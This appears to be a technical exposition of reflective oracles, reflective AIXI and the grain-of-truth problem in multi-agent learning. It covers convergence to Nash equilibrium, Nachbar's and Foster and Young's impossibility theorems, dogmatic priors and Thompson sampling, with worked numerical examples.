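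The full class includes a fair coin, which gives every string a positive probability. Each round therefore has some chance of success, and the predictor halts with probability 1. It may need on the order of $2^{100}$ rounds for a hundred coin tosses. A commenter on the forum post *single bit reflective oracles are enough* nevertheless wrote reflective versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI in Haskell, and described the code as unpolished but free of type errors.

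The procedure requires prior weights that sum to 1. The usual weights are $2^{-K(T)}$, where $K(T)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the machine $T$. A program can approximate these weights only from below, and they sum to less than 1, so the first step sometimes runs forever. For example, suppose the weights sum to 0.9 and the mixture gives the data a probability of 0.001. In each round, the predictor gets stuck with probability 0.1 and accepts a machine with probability 0.001, so it outputs a bit only about 1% of the time. The oracle can assign the other 99% of the probability almost arbitrarily, so the forecast no longer reflects the data. Wyeth and colleagues note that the 2015 proof does not extend to such weights.

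### An environment that contradicts the forecast

The predictor can face an environment that always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The environment queries the oracle on whether the predictor outputs 1 on the data so far with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Ordinary Solomonoff induction is not guaranteed to be accurate here because an environment that contains the predictor is not computable, as jessicata explains. With a reflective oracle, this environment is one of the predictor's hypotheses. Fallenstein and colleagues state in their talk that the predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities in every environment computable with the oracle, and that the forecast in this one is 1/2.

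Let $f$ be the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1. If $f$ is above 1/2, the environment outputs 0 with certainty, and if $f$ is below 1/2, it outputs 1 with certainty. The forecast is therefore either exactly 1/2 or wrong by more than 1/2. By dominance, if the environment has prior weight $w$, the expected sum of the squared errors is at most $\tfrac12\ln(1/w)$. Each forecast other than 1/2 adds more than 1/4 to this sum, so the predictor makes fewer than $2\ln(1/w)$ such forecasts on average, which is fewer than 28 for a weight of one in a million. After the last one, it always forecasts exactly 1/2.

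It may seem odd that a weighted average of infinitely many hypotheses can equal exactly 1/2 at every step. This is possible because the environment is one of those hypotheses and its behavior depends on the oracle's answer. Suppose the predictor's current belief in this environment is 0.8, and the remaining hypotheses on average give the next bit a probability of 0.6 of being 1. If the environment outputs 1 with probability $e$, the forecast is

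$$f = 0.8\,e + 0.2\cdot 0.6 = 0.8\,e+0.12$$

If $e=0$, the forecast $f$ would be 0.12, and the environment would have to output 1. If $e=1$, $f$ would be 0.92, and the environment would have to output 0. The only consistent value is $e=0.475$, which makes $f$ exactly 1/2.

If the belief in this environment is 0.1, the forecast is $0.1\,e+0.54$. This is above 1/2 whatever $e$ is, so the environment outputs 0 and the forecast is wrong. The error shifts belief towards the environment, which had assigned probability 1 to the bit 0. As this belief approaches 1, the environment's probability of outputting 1 approaches 1/2. Its output is then almost indistinguishable from fair coin tosses, so no predictor could do much better.

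### The class of reflective environments

An agent's hypotheses also have to respond to its actions. Fallenstein defined an environment as a machine that takes the history and the first few bits of the next percept as input, and outputs the next bit of that percept. For example, if the machine outputs 1 first with probability 0.5, 0 after that 1 with probability 0.4, and 1 after 10 with probability 0.9, then the percept 101 has probability $0.5\cdot0.4\cdot0.9=0.18$. Actions are only inputs, so the environment assigns them no probabilities.

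Leike and colleagues adopted this definition in 2016. They list all probabilistic machines $T_1,T_2,\ldots$ that can query a fixed reflective oracle $O$, and use the oracle to complete each one:

$$\mathcal{M}^O_{\text{refl}}=\left\{\overline{\lambda}^O_{T_1},\ \overline{\lambda}^O_{T_2},\ \ldots\right\}$$

This is the *class of reflective environments*. The bar stands for completion, so every machine gives a proper environment and a program can list the whole class. Wyeth and colleagues contrast this class with the environments estimable without an oracle. No program can list exactly those environments, because the program would have to determine which machines halt.

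Next, each environment $\nu$ in the class gets a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$. The weights need only be lower semicomputable, so $2^{-K(T)}$ is allowed. If $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, the mixture gives the next percept the probability

$$\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{\nu} b_t(\nu)\,\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),\qquad b_t(\nu)=\frac{w(\nu)}{\overline{\xi}(e_{<t}\mid a_{<t})}\,\nu(e_{<t}\mid a_{<t})$$

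where $e_{<t}$ and $a_{<t}$ are the earlier percepts and actions, and $b_t(\nu)$ is the current belief in $\nu$. This belief grows if $\nu$ has predicted the past percepts better than the mixture has. The denominator is $\overline\xi$, the completion of $\xi$.

### Why the mixture belongs to its own class

Leike and colleagues have to show that some machine with the oracle outputs each percept with the probability that $\xi$ gives it. Ordinary Solomonoff induction fails here because its forecast is a ratio whose denominator a program can approximate only from below, and each rise in the denominator lowers the ratio. In their construction, the denominator is the probability of the past percepts under a completed machine. Binary search with the oracle can estimate this probability, and those that each $\nu$ assigns, to any precision from above as well as from below. The weights $w(\nu)$ can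 be approximated only from below, but they appear only in the numerator. A machine can therefore compute estimates of $\xi$ that only rise towards the true value.

Wyeth and colleagues describe how a machine can turn such estimates into random outputs. The machine draws a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time. Whenever the estimate for a percept rises, the machine assigns that percept the next free piece of the interval, equal in length to the rise. Once the digits drawn so far are enough to place the number in an assigned piece, the machine outputs that piece's percept and stops. If the probabilities of all percepts sum to 0.8, the last fifth of the interval stays unassigned, and the machine runs forever with probability 0.2. This machine is on the list $T_1,T_2,\ldots$, so its completion $\overline\xi$ is in the class.

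$\xi$ can be defined in terms of its own completion $\overline\xi$ because the forecast at step $t$ uses $\overline\xi$ only for the percepts before step $t$. At the first step there are no earlier percepts, so the denominator is 1. The first forecast and its completion supply the denominator for the second step, and so on. Wyeth and colleagues give the program for the corresponding mixture over policies. The program obtains its own source code and queries the oracle about itself on the shorter history, without running itself.

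Dominance follows from the fact that completion never lowers a probability:

$$\overline\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})\;\ge\;\overline\xi(e_{<t}\mid a_{<t})\;\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\;=\;\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})$$

The equality holds because the factor $\overline\xi(e_{<t}\mid a_{<t})$ cancels the denominator in the definition of $\xi$. No term in the last sum is negative, so $\overline\xi$ gives the percepts at least $w(\nu)$ times the probability that $\nu$ gives them.

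For example, let a fair coin have weight 0.5 and a two-headed coin 0.3, with 0.2 missing. For the first toss, $\xi$ gives heads 0.55 and tails 0.25. Suppose the first two tosses are heads:

- If the oracle assigns the missing 0.2 to tails, $\overline\xi$ gives the first head 0.55. The beliefs in the two coins become 0.455 and 0.545, and $\xi$ gives the second head 0.773.
- If the oracle assigns it to heads, $\overline\xi$ gives the first head 0.75. The beliefs become 0.333 and 0.4, and $\xi$ gives the second head 0.567.

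In both cases, the product is $0.5\cdot\tfrac14+0.3\cdot1=0.425$. The second completion can only increase it. When the weights sum to 1, $\overline\xi$ is the exact Bayesian mixture. When weight is missing, it may not be, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that the proofs require only dominance.

As with AIXI, dominance guarantees that in every environment in the class, a policy's value under $\overline\xi$ converges to its true value along the history that the policy produces.

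### Choosing an action with one query

*Reflective AIXI* is a policy that maximizes value when the environment is $\overline\xi$. Suppose it has two actions, $a$ and $b$, and let $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ be the values of taking each one now and acting optimally afterwards. The oracle supplies the probability of each percept, so a machine can search the tree of possible futures to some depth. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so those beyond this depth can add at most their share of the total discount weight. With a discount of 0.9 per step, this share is below 0.01% after 88 steps. With two possible percepts, a tree of that depth has about $10^{53}$ branches, but it is finite. The machine can therefore compute both values to any precision if it can also compute the sum of the discounts.

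As in single games, when two actions have equal value, no degree of precision in estimating those values can show that they are tied. If the agent stops at a fixed precision and picks the action with the higher estimate, it sometimes takes the worse action when the values are close.

Leike and colleagues instead use the comparison that works for single games. They construct a machine that outputs 1 with probability

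$$\frac{V(a)-V(b)+1}{2}$$

and 0 otherwise. The agent asks the oracle whether this machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and takes $a$ if the answer is 1 and $b$ if it is 0.

| $V(a)$ | $V(b)$ | Probability of output 1 | Oracle's answer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 | always 1 | $a$ |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.45 | always 0 | $b$ |
| 0.7 | 0.699998 | 0.500001 | always 1 | $a$ |
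| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 1 or 0, possibly at random | $a$ or $b$ |

The agent's action is optimal in every case, so a machine with the oracle can carry out an optimal policy for every environment in the class. According to Leike and colleagues, the 2015 paper stated this result in the form of an algorithm but did not prove it. The theorem also applies to reflective AIXI, because $\overline\xi$ is in the class. A machine with the oracle can therefore simulate a world that contains several reflective AIXIs, provided it can simulate the rest of that world, so the world is among each agent's hypotheses. The talk adds that reflective AIXIs that learn they are in such a world will, roughly, play a Nash equilibrium.

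### Why the policy has to randomize

Every environment also has a deterministic optimal policy, for instance one that always takes $a$ when actions tie. But Leike and colleagues note that such policies typically can't be computed with the oracle.

No deterministic policy that a machine with the oracle can compute is optimal in the following environment. The environment sends the agent the description of a machine, one random bit at a time, and gives no reward until the description is complete. It then computes which action that machine would take after the same history. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its next action is different and 0 if it is the same, and no reward after that. The random bits may describe the very machine that computes the agent's policy, in which case the agent gets 0, although the other action would have given it 1.

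The policy that queries the oracle does not have this problem. Suppose the environment sends this policy's description, and the policy takes $a$ with probability above 1/2. Then $b$ is more likely to differ from the predicted action, so $b$ has the higher value and the oracle's answer makes the agent take $b$ with certainty, which is a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. The policy therefore takes each action with probability 1/2, and both have the same expected reward.

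Ordinary AIXI has no comparable way to handle ties, and Leike and Hutter showed that only a near-optimal version of it is limit computable. A program can compute estimates that converge to AIXI's values, so if two actions differ in value, the estimate for the better one eventually stays higher. If they tie, the higher estimate can keep switching between them, so that the program's choice never settles. A stronger oracle could recognise ties, but AIXI's hypotheses do not have access to one.

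Reflective AIXI compares the expected values of actions using an oracle that its hypotheses can also query. If that oracle is limit computable, approximations to the probabilities of its answers converge even when two actions tie, so an exactly optimal policy is limit computable too. The drawback is that the oracle determines what the agent does in a tie.

### The environment that rewards deviation

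Randomizing also changes the outcome in $\mu$, the environment from the proof that AIXI is uncomputable. This environment runs a copy of the agent's policy and gives a reward of 1 at every step, starting when the agent first deviates from the copy. AIXI never gets any reward in a version of $\mu$ that is powerful enough to copy it. With a reflective oracle, $\mu$ is in the agent's hypothesis class.

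Suppose the agent has two actions and knows that it is in $\mu$. The copy follows the same policy but makes its own oracle calls, so its random choices are independent of the agent's. If the policy favored one action, the other would be more likely to produce a deviation and would therefore be better. By the same reasoning as before, the agent and the copy each choose both actions with probability 1/2, so they differ at each step with probability 1/2. With a discount of 0.9, the agent's value $v$ satisfies

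$$v=\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0.9\,v$$

so $v$ is about 0.91, out of a maximum of 1. An agent that still has to learn that it is in $\mu$ may take longer to deviate. But it cannot match the copy with certainty forever, because deviating would come to look better as its estimate of its own value fell towards zero.

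## In what sense is the grain-of-truth problem solved, and why do the impossibility theorems not forbid it?

Leike and colleagues present their solution to the grain-of-truth problem as a corollary of two results about reflective AIXI. The class of environments that machines with the oracle can compute contains its own universal mixture, and a machine with the oracle can carry out an optimal policy for any environment in the class. Such a machine can therefore carry out a Bayes-optimal policy for the mixture under any lower semicomputable prior.

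Suppose three such agents, each with its own prior, trade in a simulated market, and one of them randomly departs from its optimal policy one time in a hundred. If the market, like the agents, is a program with access to the oracle, each agent's prior gives positive weight to the environment that agent faces. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper to find a nontrivial class of hypotheses with this property.

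### What the 2016 paper left out

The corollary gives each agent a grain of truth about its environment, but Kalai and Lehrer's question is more specific, because their agents know the game and need a separate belief about each other agent's policy. The 2016 prior ranges over environments, each of which combines a game with the agents in it. Leike and colleagues wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately implies convergence for reflective agents in a known repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues object that the paper neither proved this nor explicitly constructed the class of policies the theorem requires.

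The 2016 paper also stated an unnecessary condition, that every agent must know that the others are Bayesian. The agents must be Bayesian, since the theorem assumes that they play best responses to their beliefs, but they need not know this about one another. In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, an agent does not even know the others' payoffs, and it would have no use for them because it does not assume that the others play well. It considers every policy in the class, however foolish, and learns from experience which ones fit the others' behavior.

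Wyeth announced the 2025 paper in a forum post, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, and joked that its title could have been "A Formal Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem". The post describes the 2025 paper as a not-yet-published journal version of the 2016 paper.

### Two versions of the property

Wyeth and colleagues define the property for a class of policies $\mathcal{P}$ and a class of games $\mathcal{G}$. Take any game in $\mathcal{G}$, let the other agents follow any policies in $\mathcal{P}$, and let $\xi_i$ be agent $i$'s beliefs about its environment. The two classes have the *grain-of-truth property* if the following holds for every agent:

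- The agent's subjective environment is absolutely continuous with respect to $\xi_i$. This means that $\xi_i$ gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in that environment.
- Some Bayes-optimal policy for $\xi_i$ belongs to $\mathcal{P}$.

The *strong* grain-of-truth property also requires the agent's hypotheses to include the subjective environment with positive weight, so that the agent's beliefs dominate it.

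For example, suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to an opponent that always cooperates and 1/2 to one that always defects. The actual opponent tosses a coin before the game to choose between cooperating and defecting, then repeats that action forever. The opponent's policy is not among the agent's hypotheses, so the agent lacks a grain of truth in the strong sense, but the agent's beliefs still give every event the right probability. The ordinary property is enough for known repeated games, while agents that also have to learn the game need a form of the strong one.

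### A policy that stands for an unknown opponent

The class in the 2025 paper, $\mathcal{P}^O_{\text{refl}}$, consists of all policies that machines can compute with the oracle $O$. As the coin-tossing opponent illustrates, being unsure which of two policies an opponent follows is equivalent to facing a single policy that picks one of them at random at the start (Kuhn's theorem). An agent can therefore represent its beliefs about an opponent as one policy, $\zeta$, which has to dominate every policy in the class.

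If the prior weights sum to 1, $\zeta$ can simply be the weighted average of all the policies. If they sum to less, Wyeth and colleagues use the same construction as for the mixture over environments, here in the form of a program $Q$. After a history $h_{<t}$ with past actions $a_{<t}$ and percepts $e_{<t}$, it outputs the action $a$ with probability

$$\lambda^O_Q(a\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\frac{\pi(a_{<t}\mid e_{<t})}{\zeta(a_{<t}\mid e_{<t})}\,\pi(a\mid h_{<t})$$

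where $\zeta$ is the completion of $Q$ itself. The denominator is never zero, because the class includes a policy that chooses all its actions at random. $\zeta$ dominates every policy in the class for the same reason that the completed mixture over environments dominates its hypotheses.

### Convergence in a known repeated game

Now let several agents play a computable repeated game. Each knows the game and its own rewards, sees what the others do, and believes that every other agent independently follows $\zeta$. The argument has four steps:

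1. An agent's model of its environment consists of the game and one copy of $\zeta$ for each of the others. A machine with the oracle can compute all of these, so it can compute the whole model.
2. A machine with the oracle can then also carry out a best response to this model, by querying the oracle about which action is better. This best response is in $\mathcal{P}^O_{\text{refl}}$.
3. $\zeta$ dominates every policy in the class, including the best responses that the other agents actually play.
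4. No agent therefore gives probability zero to anything that has a positive probability of happening. This is the condition of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

It follows that, for every positive epsilon, there is almost surely a step after which play is within epsilon of the play of some epsilon-Nash equilibrium. "Within epsilon" means that, with high probability, the probabilities of future play are close to those under the equilibrium.

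Before that step, play can be far from equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who has chosen rock in most earlier games. Playing paper is then sensible, although in equilibrium both players choose all three actions equally often. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian agent to begin with an equilibrium policy.

In repeated matching pennies, where agent 1 wants the coins to match and agent 2 wants them to differ, the theorem predicts nearly fair coin tosses if the agents care almost only about the next reward. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be their probabilities of playing heads. In a single round, the amounts the agents could gain by switching to their best actions sum to $|h_1-\tfrac12|+|h_2-\tfrac12|$. If neither can gain more than 0.01, both probabilities must lie between 0.48 and 0.52.

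### Why agents that need not randomize do so

An agent that maximizes expected reward never has to randomize, since it can break ties in a fixed order. But if both agents in matching pennies never randomized, they could not also learn to predict each other, because the one about to lose would switch.

Wyeth and colleagues explain that the deterministic best responses may lie outside the class. The best response in the class acts on the oracle's answer, which may be random in a tie.

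The agents' forecasts then behave like those of a reflective predictor in an environment that contradicts it. Suppose both agents care only about the next reward, and each gives probability 0.8 to the other's true policy, while its remaining hypotheses predict heads with an average probability of 0.6. If agent 1's forecast were above 1/2, agent 1 would always play heads. Agent 2 would expect this and always play tails, which would put agent 1's forecast below 1/2. As in the predictor's case, both forecasts must be exactly 1/2, and both agents play heads with probability 0.475. This probability approaches 1/2 as the probability each agent gives to the other's true policy approaches 1.

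Earlier in the game, each agent might give the true policy a probability of only 0.1. With the same remaining hypotheses, each then expects the other to play heads, whatever the other actually does. Agent 1 always plays heads and loses, but each loss strengthens its belief in agent 2's true policy.

The theorem thus applies to Bayesian agents whose tie-breaking is computable with the oracle. An agent that always played heads in a tie would have the same expected reward under its own beliefs, but its policy might not be in the class. In that case the other agent's prior might not cover it, and nothing would guarantee convergence.

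### Equilibrium among agents that know one another's policies

Agents that know one another's policies from the start have nothing to learn, so an equilibrium among them does not solve the grain-of-truth problem. Leike and colleagues showed, however, that every multi-agent environment computable with the oracle has an equilibrium of policies that are also computable with it. *Reflective Oracles* had shown this only for games played once.

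Leike proves in his thesis that these policies are well defined, even though each agent's best response depends on the others' best responses. There is a procedure that takes programs for the game and for all the agents' policies, and returns a program for agent $i$'s best response. Agent $i$'s own program applies this procedure to the game and to all the agents' programs, including itself, and then runs the result. Such programs exist because a program can obtain its own source code. They all halt because the procedure passes descriptions of the programs to the oracle instead of running them.

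The resulting equilibrium is *subgame perfect*, which means that every policy is a best response after every history, even one that never occurs. Other Nash equilibria can rest on empty threats. Suppose agent 1 proposes how to divide ten coins, and neither agent gets anything if agent 2 refuses. If agent 2's policy is to refuse any offer below nine, agent 1's best response is to offer nine, and the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. But if agent 1 did offer two coins, agent 2 would do better to accept, so this equilibrium is not subgame perfect.

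With a limit-computable oracle, every computable multi-agent environment has a limit-computable subgame-perfect equilibrium. Agents that learn from play generally do not reach such an equilibrium, because they get no evidence about what the others would do after histories that never occur.

### Nachbar's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer's work led to several impossibility theorems. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, illustrates the difficulty with two agents who each believe that the other plays heads with a fixed but unknown probability. Their beliefs do not exclude any probability, so they can learn any such policy. But each agent's best response depends on how often the other has played heads so far, so each follows a more sophisticated policy than the other believes possible.

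Nachbar's theorem generalizes this example. In Leike's formulation, no class of policies can meet all of the following conditions:

- **Learnability.** Each agent learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry.** The class also contains simple modifications of its policies, such as those that result from renaming the actions.
- **Purity.** There is an $\varepsilon>0$ such that every randomizing policy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class. The counterpart takes only actions that the randomizing policy would take with probability above $\varepsilon$.
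- **Consistency.** Each agent always has an $\varepsilon$-best response in the class, which is a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

The theorem applies to repeated games like matching pennies, where no action is always at least as good as the others and a player does worse by being predictable. An agent whose action the other can foresee gets 0, while tossing a fair coin secures an expected reward of 1/2. The theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is always the better action in a single round. The small class of grim-trigger policies for that game therefore does not conflict with the theorem.

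The proof uses what Nachbar calls an *evil twin*. For any policy of agent 1, this is a policy of agent 2 that makes agent 1's policy a bad choice once agent 1 has learned to predict agent 2. In matching pennies, the conditions supply a twin for every policy $\sigma$ of agent 1:

1. By purity, $\sigma$ has a deterministic counterpart $\sigma'$, and $\sigma$ takes the same action as $\sigma'$ with probability above $\varepsilon$ at every step.
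2. Swapping heads and tails in the output of $\sigma'$ gives a policy that always shows the opposite side. By symmetry, this policy is in the class, so agent 2 might follow it.
3. By learnability, agent 1 would come to predict this policy and could then win every round.
4. But $\sigma$ keeps taking the action of $\sigma'$ with probability above $\varepsilon$, and each time it does, agent 1 loses. So $\sigma$ eventually falls short of the best response by about $\varepsilon$ or more, which contradicts consistency for a small enough margin.

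Nachbar (2005) describes the consequence loosely in the abstract of the *Econometrica* version, saying that if the sets of policies the agents anticipate are rich enough and learnable, neither agent anticipates any of the other's best responses.

The 1997 version of the theorem left open whether agents could avoid the conflict by both randomizing and accepting nearly optimal policies. Nachbar showed in 2003 that they cannot. Randomizing alone does not solve the problem either, because the 1997 paper had already established the conflict for all policies that ordinary Turing machines with a source of random numbers can carry out, at least if the agents care little about later rewards.

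### A randomizing policy without a deterministic counterpart

The class $\mathcal{P}^O_{\text{refl}}$ satisfies three of the four conditions. Agents with a dominant prior learn to predict each other, a machine with the oracle can rename the actions of any policy, and the class contains best responses. The fourth condition, purity, must therefore fail, and Leike constructs a policy $\pi$ to show how.

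Let $T_1,T_2,\ldots$ be a list of all machines that can query the oracle, and call the two actions 0 and 1. At step $t$, the policy $\pi$ asks the oracle whether $T_t$ outputs 1 after the current history with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the list began with the three machines below, $\pi$ would begin as follows:

| Step | Machine | Oracle's answer | Action of $\pi$ |
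|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always outputs 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Always outputs 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Asks the oracle the same question about itself and outputs the opposite of the answer | 1 or 0, with probability 1/2 each | 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each |

Every deterministic policy in the class comes from some machine $T_k$ on the list. At step $k$, the oracle has to return that machine's action, so $\pi$ takes the other action with certainty and gives the machine's action probability zero. Purity therefore fails, because it requires the class to contain a deterministic policy that never takes an action to which $\pi$ gives probability zero.

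An ordinary coin-tossing program that always halts has a deterministic counterpart, which calculates the probability of each action to within 1/8 and takes the action with the higher estimate. With a reflective oracle, when a probability is exactly 1/2, two runs of the binary search for it can end on different sides of 1/2, so choosing the higher estimate may itself be random.

Without purity, the first step in constructing the evil twin fails. Agent 2 can still ask the oracle about agent 1's policy and do the opposite of the answer. But if agent 1 plays heads with probability exactly 1/2, the answer may be random, so agent 2 gains nothing by asking.

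Norman (2022) avoids the conflict by weakening learnability instead. To converge to equilibrium, Bayesian agents only have to be able to learn optimal play, not every possible play. Norman shows that this weaker form of learnability is compatible with consistency in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including an important class that contains coordination games.

### Foster and Young's randomly perturbed payoffs

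Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a different impossibility theorem in 2001. A manuscript of their work, *Impossibility of predicting* (2012), describes very simple games in which rational agents almost never learn to predict each other and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem holds for any priors and learning rules, however far ahead the agents look. The forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* concludes from this theorem and Nachbar's that the grain-of-truth requirement is very strict. It suggests replacing Bayesian learning with infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent's hypotheses can describe its environment incompletely.

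In Foster and Young's games, chance adds a small random number to the payoffs before play begins. Suppose agent 1 gets $1+u$ for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, where $u$ is a real number drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1. Only agent 1 knows $u$, and both agents care only about the next reward. If agent 1 expects heads with probability $f$, its two actions are equally good only if

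$$(1+u)\,f=1-f$$

For a given forecast $f$, at most one value of $u$ satisfies this equation, and the same is true after every later history. There are only countably many histories, so with probability 1, agent 1 is never indifferent between its actions and never randomizes.

Anyone who knows $u$ can therefore predict agent 1's actions with certainty, but agent 2 does not know $u$. In one possible course of the game, agent 1 plays heads if $u$ lies in the upper half of the range that agent 2 still considers possible, and tails if it lies in the lower half. Each action halves the range. At every step, agent 2 considers heads and tails equally likely, although $u$ already determines agent 1's action, so agent 2's forecasts never improve. If agent 2 learned to predict agent 1, it would win every round, and if agent 1 could foresee this, it would change its action.

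Leike and, later, Wyeth and colleagues reply that perturbation by arbitrary real numbers is impossible in their setting, because the class is countable and each member has a positive prior weight. Suppose, for example, that $u$ can only be 0 or 0.1, with equal probability. Agent 1 might again start with heads if $u=0.1$ and tails if $u=0$, but now agent 2 can infer the exact value from this single action. If $u$ is 0.1, the only equilibrium from then on is for agent 1 to toss a fair coin and for agent 2 to play heads with probability $1/2.1$, or about 0.476. Agent 2 can play heads with exactly this probability because it no longer has to allow for other values of $u$.

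Both agents must then be exactly indifferent. The reply is that the oracle can influence their beliefs enough to ensure this, because the mixture includes machines that sometimes loop and the oracle determines how they are completed. The oracle also determines the agents' actions in a tie, which alone kept both forecasts at exactly 1/2 in the earlier example.

### What the reply concedes

Foster and Young's theorem remains true, and the only reason it does not apply to the reflective agents is that their payoffs come from a countable set. A number drawn from a continuous distribution has infinitely many random digits, and with probability 1 no machine can compute it, even with a given reflective oracle. By Foster and Young's measure, the games in which reflective agents converge are therefore a negligible fraction of all games. Still, these games include every repeated game whose payoffs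 a program can calculate. Requiring computable payoffs is hardly a restriction for agents that play in software, but it is a stronger assumption if the payoffs depend on physical quantities that vary continuously.

The payoffs also affect how long the agents take to learn. If $u$ has 100 random binary digits and each action reveals one of them, agent 1's play can remain deterministic but unpredictable for 100 steps. Each extra digit can add a step, so no deadline for convergence holds for all computable payoffs. Foster and Young's result corresponds to the case with infinitely many digits.

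Their argument also depends on the agents maximizing exactly. In the example, if both agents tossed a fair coin, agent 1 would lose at most 0.025 per step compared with its best action. Agents that tolerated a loss of this size could randomize even when their actions were not tied in value. They would still need the oracle, because Nachbar's theorem also applies to agents with nearly optimal policies.

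The exact indifference of reflective agents also depends on their sharing one oracle. It supplies both agent 1's forecast of agent 2 and the random answer on which agent 2 acts, and the conditions on the oracle guarantee that the two are consistent. Nachbar concluded that agents can both predict and optimize only if their beliefs already contain a kind of equilibrium assumption, although they need not know each other's policies. The shared oracle is such an assumption, because reflective agents all rely on the same answers to predict one another, even though they can start with different priors and play badly for a long time.

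## Do the agents still reach equilibrium when they do not know the game?

Bayesian agents with a grain of truth approach equilibrium in a repeated game they know, but they can fail to if they have to learn the game. An agent may consider an action so dangerous that it never tries it, and so never learns whether it is. Leike and colleagues therefore turned to Thompson sampling agents, which sometimes act on hypotheses they consider unlikely. These agents approach equilibrium in every computable multi-agent environment, although they may do themselves lasting harm in the process.

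### Dogmatic priors

Dominance makes an agent's predictions accurate only along the history that its own policy produces. In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, false beliefs about untried actions do not prevent equilibrium play, because some policies of the other agents would make those beliefs true. An agent that does not know the game can also be wrong about the rewards for untried actions, and then there may be no policies of the other agents that would make its beliefs true.

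Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a prior that makes such a mistake permanent. An agent with a *dogmatic prior* is nearly certain that it will get zero reward forever if it ever deviates from some fixed policy $\pi$, which can be any computable policy. The construction starts from a universal mixture $\xi$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that produces the same percepts as $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and zero reward forever from the first deviation. For a small positive $\varepsilon$, the new mixture is

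$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This mixture still gives positive weight to every hypothesis in the class, because $\xi$ does. An agent that uses it therefore has a grain of truth. But suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$, so that the agent's belief in $\nu$ is 10/11 and its belief in $\xi$ is 1/11:

1. While the agent follows $\pi$, both $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every percept the same probability, so no experience changes these two beliefs.
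2. After a deviation, the agent would get nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$. It therefore values a deviation at no more than 1/11, or about 0.09.
3. As long as it expects more than 0.1 from following $\pi$, it follows $\pi$.

A single deviation that earned any reward would refute $\nu$, but the agent never makes one. By its own beliefs, it is acting optimally.

Leike and Hutter consider the universal machine behind such a prior unnatural, but it can run the original machine's programs with only a small increase in their length. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, four extra bits are enough. There is also no satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would exclude it.

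### Two dogmatic agents play matching pennies

Leike and colleagues applied this construction to repeated matching pennies, in which agent 1 wins if the coins match and agent 2 wins if they differ. Neither agent knows the game or that there is another agent. Agent 1's prior is dogmatic about repeating heads, heads, tails, and agent 2's prior is dogmatic about always playing heads. Agent 1 wins two rounds out of three, so their average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3.

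With a discount of 0.9 per step, agent 1's value moves between about 0.63 and 0.70 over the cycle, and agent 2's between about 0.30 and 0.37. Each agent's estimate of its own value is positive from the start and converges to these values. So for small enough $\varepsilon$, the estimates never fall below $\varepsilon$ and neither agent ever changes its policy.

This is not an equilibrium, since each agent could win every round against the other's policy, agent 1 by always playing heads and agent 2 by repeating tails, tails, heads. Agent 1 also could not threaten a punishment that would justify agent 2's fear. Agent 2 can secure an expected reward of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every round, whatever agent 1 does, so no Nash equilibrium leaves it with 1/3. Agent 2 would know this if it knew the payoffs.

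The agents predict very accurately throughout. Agent 1 correctly expects to lose every third round, but it believes that it would lose all later rewards if it played heads in that round. Leike and colleagues conclude that no meaningful convergence theorem holds for Bayesian agents in unknown multi-agent environments without further assumptions about the agents' priors.

### Asymptotic optimality

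The failure already occurs with a single agent. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, researchers had conjectured that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau showed that it does not. A policy $\pi$ that does learn to act optimally, in the following sense, is *asymptotically optimal in mean*:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi\!\left[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\right]\to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

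for every environment $\mu$ in the class. Here $V_\mu^*(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve in $\mu$ from the current history onwards. The difference in brackets is therefore what the agent still loses by not knowing the environment. Losses from earlier mistakes do not count.

The definition allows infinitely many mistakes if they become improbable enough. For example, an agent that makes a serious mistake at each step $t$ independently with probability $1/t$ will almost surely make infinitely many mistakes, but its expected loss tends to zero. A stricter version requires the loss itself to tend to zero almost surely. No deterministic policy can achieve this in general environments, because an agent has to keep exploring, sometimes for long stretches.

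### How Thompson sampling works

Thompson sampling dates from 1933. It was originally a method for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that a version of it is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments. The agent repeats two steps:

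1. Draw an environment $\rho$ at random, with probability equal to the current belief in it.
2. Follow an optimal policy for $\rho$ for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.

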